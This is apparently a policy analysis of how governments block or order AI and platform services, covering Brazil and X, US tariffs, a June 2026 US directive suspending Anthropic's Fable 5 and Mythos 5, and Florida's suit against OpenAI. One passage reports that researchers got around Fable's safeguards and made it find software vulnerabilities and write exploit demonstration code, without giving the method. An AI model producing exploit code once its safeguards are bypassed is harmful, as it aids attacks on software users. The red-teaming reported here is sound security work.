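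Control of future releases matters because, if open models keep improving at their present rate, last year's weights will soon compare poorly with new ones. However, several Chinese and American companies publish strong models, so users who can't get one developer's next release can use another's. Brand and Lambert report that China's commerce ministry has proposed requiring approval before companies share frontier models abroad, but that the draft would automatically approve open-source technology.

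### Are national orders against open models futile?

One argument against blocking open weights is that it is futile. No one can recall the weights, a banned repository has mirrors, and a customer can change hosts in an afternoon. A country can't monitor every private computer, and trying would require surveillance that most courts would reject. If the developer has no office or customers in the country, an order against it only creates a record that it disobeyed.

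One can still argue that open weights only change which companies the state must order to comply. Most people can't afford the hardware to run leading models themselves, so they use them through an employer, a product or a host. Many of those companies have local licenses and bank accounts, so the state can enforce orders against them. Some people would still get around the block, but governments accept incomplete enforcement in other fields. A pesticide ban works if farms and shops obey it, even if some old bottles stay in garden sheds.

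The memory figures support the second argument for the largest models and the first for small ones. But Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. If that still holds, an order to hosts and deployers can keep a new capability from most private users for only about a year, after which they can run an equivalent model at home. That may be long enough to repair vulnerable software or prepare schools for a new kind of cheating.

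How well a block works depends as much on the kind of harm as on the size of the model. If a state objects to banks making loan decisions with an unreliable model, it can enforce an order against the banks whether or not the weights are public. If it objects to fake nude pictures, a model that can make them already runs on a laptop, so orders to companies will stop only the people who wanted an easy tool. In January 2026 that probably described most of the people making these pictures, since they only had to type a reply to a photo on X. For the rest, the state has to prosecute the person who makes or shares the picture.

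## The developer's home government: retaliation and orders of its own

Most of the disputes so far have been between a host state and a developer. The developer's home state can punish the host state for its order, which makes a block harder to sustain. It can also give the developer orders of its own, which are much harder to refuse than the host state's. The United States used the first method against Brazil from July 2025 and the second against Anthropic in June 2026.

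### American reprisals against Brazil

On July 15, 2025, nine months after X returned to Brazil, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer opened an investigation of the country under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. Section 301 allows tariffs in response to foreign practices that are unreasonable or discriminatory and burden American commerce. Greer said he was investigating "Brazil's attacks on American social media companies" along with other trade practices (USTR, 2025).

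Two weeks later, President Trump declared a national emergency in *Executive Order 14323* (2025) and imposed an additional 40% duty on many Brazilian goods. He gave two main reasons. One was that Brazilian officials, above all Moraes, had ordered American platforms to remove posts and accounts and hand over user data, and had punished refusals with fines, asset freezes and suspension. Trump objected especially to orders that affected people in the United States. His other reason was the prosecution of Bolsonaro for his conduct after losing the 2022 election.

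Trump promised to match any tariff increase by Brazil. He might ease the duty if Brazil took "significant steps" and aligned itself sufficiently with American policy, but he did not list any court orders for Brazil to withdraw. Brazil therefore couldn't tell what would be enough. DeepSeek faced a similar problem when Italy banned it without listing conditions for its return.

On the same day, the US Treasury sanctioned Moraes under the Global Magnitsky Act, which freezes the American assets of people the government considers human rights abusers. The official grounds were arbitrary pre-trial detention and violation of freedom of expression, according to the State Department's *Global Magnitsky Human Rights Accountability Act Annual Report* (2026). In September, the Treasury also sanctioned his wife, Viviane Barci, and a company that held the family's homes. The sanctions penalized Moraes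 personally for his decisions, much as he had threatened X's Brazilian administrator with personal fines and arrest.

### Platform orders and the Bolsonaro trial

The American measures had overlapping grounds, and some ended for reasons unrelated to platforms.

| Measure | Were platform orders a stated ground? | Was the Bolsonaro trial a stated ground? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% duty, July 2025 | Yes | Yes | Partly rolled back from November 2025; struck down in February 2026 |
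| Sanctions on Moraes, July 2025 | Yes | Yes, in the Treasury's announcement | Lifted December 12, 2025 |
| 25% tariff after the Section 301 investigation, July 2026 | Yes, as part of one of six grounds | No | In effect since July 22, 2026 |

When the Treasury announced the sanctions, it accused Moraes of censorship and politicized prosecutions, including Bolsonaro's, according to Hughes (2025). But when the United States lifted them, a senior official cited only the prosecutions, welcoming a bill Brazil's lower house had just passed that would greatly shorten the sentences of Bolsonaro and others. A source in Brazil's presidency said the country had given nothing in return, according to Reuters' *US lifts sanctions on Brazil judge targeted by Trump* (2025). Neither account mentions a concession on platforms, so the Bolsonaro case and better relations between the two presidents probably mattered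 more than the censorship complaint.

News reports also tied the 40% duty mainly to Bolsonaro. The Star's *Trump administration proposes 25% tariff to punish Brazil over trade practices* (2026) describes the 40% duty as punishment for his prosecution, although Trump's order discussed the platforms first and at greater length. The US Supreme Court struck that duty down.

The Section 301 tariff is clearer evidence that a state can face retaliation over platform orders alone, because the Bolsonaro trial was not among its grounds. In June 2026, Greer found that Brazilian courts had issued secret orders to remove political content and suspend the profiles of US residents, sometimes worldwide. He also objected to large fines, restrictions on companies' assets and the shutdown of at least one site (USTR, 2026). When he imposed the tariff in July, he again criticized Brazil for punishing companies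 that refused to censor political speech (USTR, 2026). But the findings also covered Brazil's payment system, ethanol tariffs, corruption, patents and deforestation, and nobody outside the negotiations can say how much of the 25% tariff was due to Brazil's treatment of platforms.

In its *Comments on the Notice of Determination Concerning Action Pursuant to Section 301* (2026), the Government of Brazil disputed the findings. It argued that its laws treat domestic and foreign companies alike, that the orders came from criminal investigations and election cases, and that every court system penalizes disobedience. The last point is convincing because courts need penalties to enforce their orders, but it doesn't address the complaint about worldwide removals, which affect what people in other countries can read.

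Drafters can avoid part of this conflict by publishing the order and limiting it to users in the host state. For an AI provider, that limit favors filtering by country over retraining the model, because retraining would also affect users in the home state and give their government a stronger reason to object.

### Whether Brazil changed course

Brazil negotiated with the United States but did not visibly ease its regulation of platforms. It enacted ECA Digital, its child-protection law for digital services, in September 2025, seven weeks after Trump's order. Authorities issued their orders over Grok's sexualized images in February 2026, and Rumble remained suspended. The Supreme Court also convicted Bolsonaro, who went to prison. The court closed its inquiry into Musk in March 2026, but there is no sign that the tariffs influenced that decision.

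After the 25% tariff, Brazil said it would use its Reciprocity Law, which allows trade countermeasures, and revive a dispute at the World Trade Organization, according to ANI's *Brazil Retaliates Against US 25% Tariff, Citing Trade Rule Violation* (2026). On November 25, 2026, Greer's office proposed an additional 10% tariff on finished aircraft, which the July tariff had exempted, and higher duties on some sugar. Brazil said the proposal was meant to make it change its rules on digital commerce and payments, among other things, and that it would not yield to the threat, according to Xinhua's *Brazil expresses indignation over proposed new U.S. tariffs* (2026).

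Brazil has a large economy, and the United States exempted several Brazilian exports that American buyers wanted, including beef and orange juice. A smaller state might not hold out as long. Suppose a host state sells $20 billion of goods a year to the home state, and a 25% tariff covers half of them. If sales stayed the same, the duties would come to $2.5 billion a year, shared between the host state's exporters and their customers. The provider in the earlier hypothetical earns only $1 billion a year in the host state. Retaliation can cost far more than the provider earns in the disputed market, and the farmers and manufacturers who pay for it may never have used the blocked service.

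The reprisals came too late to affect X's decision in 2024, but a provider that expects tariffs to end a block early now has a reason to keep refusing to comply.

### The Rumble and Trump Media suit

American companies can also turn to their home courts. In February 2025, Rumble and Trump Media, which runs Trump's social network Truth Social, sued Moraes in federal court in Florida. They challenged his authority to suspend accounts held in the United States, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Trump Media & Technology Group Corp. v. De Moraes*.

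Judge Mary Scriven ruled later that month that the companies did not need an emergency order against Moraes. According to Fox News, she found that they had no duty to comply with his orders because nobody had served the orders under the Hague Convention, the treaty for delivering court papers abroad. The companies declared victory, but Scriven based her ruling on how Brazil had delivered the orders and did not decide what a Brazilian judge may require of an American platform.

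In May 2026, the court told the companies to ask for a default, a formal record that Moraes had not responded to the suit. A default can lead to a judgment without a trial. The Government of Brazil's *The Federative Republic of Brazil's Motion to Vacate Order* asked the court to withdraw that instruction. In the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2026), dated June 23, Scriven allowed Brazil to join the case, which was still open in July.

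Even a complete victory for Rumble would not restore its service in Brazil, because Brazilian access providers must obey Brazilian courts. A victory would mainly help Rumble resist enforcement in the United States, where it has its offices and assets.

### Pressure on Europe and Britain

The United States has also threatened European governments over digital regulation. In February 2025, Trump signed a memorandum in which he threatened tariffs over foreign fines and rules aimed at American technology companies. He also told officials to examine whether EU and British policies led those companies to restrict speech. That August, he threatened to impose new tariffs on countries with digital taxes or regulations and to limit exports of American chips to them. The chip threat matters especially for AI because a country that loses access to a foreign model may need those chips to run a replacement.

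The home government can also put pressure on the companies themselves. In August 2025, Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, warned large technology companies that following EU or British rules could violate American law if it meant censoring Americans or weakening their privacy. This raises *C*, the cost of obeying the host state in the compliance condition, because a company could face penalties in one country for obeying the other.

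In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. Later that month, the US State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor. They included Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, and Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate. When Britain considered action against X over Grok's images in January 2026, Sarah Rogers, a State Department official, said the United States would not rule out any response if Britain banned X.

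No regulator is known to have dropped an AI case because of this pressure. Ofcom and the European Commission went ahead with their investigations over Grok, and the EU's AI Office went ahead with its requests to AI developers. But the public can't see cases that regulators decide not to open. It is also hard to tell how much the pressure contributed to the EU's delay of its rules for high-risk AI, since many European companies wanted the delay too.

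### The June 2026 directive to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organizations for defending computer systems. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

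The order covered foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not require the company to cut off Americans, but it applied at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so the company suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. News of the shutdown was public within five hours.

The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Using this method, Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon is one of Anthropic's biggest investors, as Masnick (2026) points out in *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models*. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model Anthropic tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration,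 though the company had an obvious interest in that result. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the government based its decision on its own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026).

#### The legal basis

The order was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a license for certain exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds for it. The first is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is an export regulation that requires a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

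Neither fits the order well. The regulation concerns particular countries, while the order excluded all foreigners. It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access.

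Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines distillation as the best argument for the government. A foreign laboratory could send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, so access might transfer some of the technology. But the rules for exports to foreigners inside the United States exclude the finished form of a program, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make sharing a finished program an export, the possibility of distillation is a weak basis for treating a chatbot's answer as one.

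An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the company regained access long before a court would normally have ruled.

#### How access returned

On June 26, the department allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, although some foreign organizations were still waiting for Mythos.

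Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to powerful models and more staff and computing power for joint research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Users in every country received the version that came out of those talks, and no other government is known to have taken part in them.

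### Why the directive worked better than a block

| | Brazil and X, 2024 | Indonesia and Grok, 2026 | United States and Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who cut access | Access providers | Access providers | The developer |
| When it began | Overnight after the order | The day the ministry announced it | The same evening |
| How people could still get in | VPNs; for a time, X's move to Cloudflare | VPNs; Grok's account on X | No known general route |
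| Length | 39 days | 22 days | 19 days |

The suspension and Brazil's block differed in speed by only hours, but the suspension was more complete. A VPN can hide a user's country, but it can't give access to a model that the developer has switched off. The suspension also covered the versions of Fable that Amazon, Google and Microsoft offered on their clouds, which a foreign access provider can't block without affecting other models.

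The directive targeted foreign nationals, but every American customer lost access too. Brazil's block, by contrast, mostly affected people in Brazil.

Anthropic disagreed with the order and called it a misunderstanding, but obeyed at once. In the compliance condition, *P* and *E* are very large when the home government gives the order, because that government can fine the company, prosecute executives and control future releases. An American developer can close an office in Brazil, but leaving the United States would mean giving up most of its business.

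The order would have had trouble meeting the European standards for blocking, because the letter gave no details of the security concern and Anthropic had no chance to fix the problem first. Kessler said such letters do not need the review by other departments that license applications receive. A host state that follows a careful procedure will usually act more slowly, and it should not treat 19 days from order to settlement as normal.

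### Florida's case against OpenAI

Florida is using an ordinary lawsuit instead of a secret letter. In September 2026, Attorney General James Uthmeier asked a court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a case that accuses the company of deceptive and harmful practices. The injunction would keep minors off ChatGPT, limit its human-like features and stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved, Scribner reports. That is narrower than the request to block ChatGPT that some headlines described.

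If the judge agrees, OpenAI would have to change ChatGPT in Florida or stop offering parts of it there. The company could limit the changes to Florida or make them nationwide. Scribner considers a complete shutdown in Florida an extreme scenario. OpenAI can contest the order, and federal law may override some state rules.

A court in Brazil could issue the same injunction, but it would struggle to enforce the part about new models, because that work takes place abroad. An American judge can hold OpenAI or Altman in contempt for disobeying. If the injunction made OpenAI delay a model until an outside reviewer approved it, customers in Japan or Kenya would also have to wait, although neither they nor their governments have a say in choosing Florida's attorney general.

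### What a host state can lose

The June directive removed only two new models, and customers could go back to Anthropic's older ones. A broader order could stop software overnight at a hospital or tax office in another country. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models. On the day the government cleared Mythos for trusted partners, another developer said it was releasing new models to a small group first because the government had asked it to. Foreign customers may therefore wait longer for future models even without a formal order.

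A state can prepare by finding out which essential services depend on a single foreign model and requiring them to keep a tested alternative. An open model on a local server is the safest choice because neither its developer nor a foreign government can switch it off remotely.

Developers can also withdraw service on their own initiative, as OpenAI did in Italy in 2023 and Anthropic did for Russian organizations in 2026. In August 2023, Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada to avoid paying publishers under a new law. Apple kept Apple Intelligence, its package of AI features, off iPhones in the EU for several months after the American launch, blaming EU competition rules.

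A provider's threat to leave a country completely is often weaker than it sounds. In the earlier hypothetical case, a network block cost the provider $450 million a year in revenue, because many customers still reached the service. If the provider left and refused all local customers, it would lose the whole $1 billion, almost twice the $550 million cost of obeying. Leaving would make sense only if staying endangered its employees or if it expected the state to give in.

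Withholding a new product costs a provider less than withdrawing an existing one. If the new product would have brought in $100 million a year, the provider forgoes that revenue but keeps everything it already earns in the country. Users can see what people elsewhere have, and may blame their own government for the delay. The state should ask the provider which provision of its law prevents the launch, and publish the answer. Sometimes the law does prohibit the product, but the company may also be using the delay to bargain or may not be ready to launch.

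### Acting jointly

Host states can make refusal far more expensive by acting together. In the hypothetical case, obeying cost $550 million because the provider expected ten more countries to ask for the same filter. If all eleven countries, with markets of the same size, issued the order together and threatened to block the service, refusing would cost the provider $470 million a year in each country, or almost $5.2 billion a year in total. Obeying would still cost $550 million. Fear of setting a precedent would no longer be a reason to refuse, because the other countries would already have made the demand.

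Joint action also makes retaliation harder. A home state can put tariffs on one country's aircraft at little cost to itself, but tariffs on eleven countries would raise prices for many more of its own consumers. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, allows it to restrict trade, services or access to public contracts when another country uses economic pressure to change the policy of the EU or one of its members. Enough member governments have to agree first, and those that export most to the United States have the most to lose.

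Countries generally have an incentive to let others act. If ten countries force a developer to fix a model for everyone, an eleventh benefits without risking tariffs. The developer's home state can strengthen this incentive by offering a trade agreement to the first country that stops enforcing.

Governments also want different things from AI companies, as South Korea and Berlin did from DeepSeek. A democracy trying to prevent fake nude pictures would not want to help another government suppress criticism of its ruler. The wider the joint demand, the more likely it is to include something that members cannot defend in their own courts.

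Regulators may face reprisals for cooperating with each other. A report by the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee accuses Brazil of "partnering with censors around the world" and treats those contacts as part of a threat to Americans' free speech. If regulators exchange test results or draft orders, American politicians are likely to demand the correspondence.

A narrow agreement would avoid some of these problems without a treaty. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines all blocked Grok within a week over the same kind of images, but each then settled with the company separately. They could have agreed on one set of test requests, run it from each country, and kept the blocks in place until Grok passed in all three.
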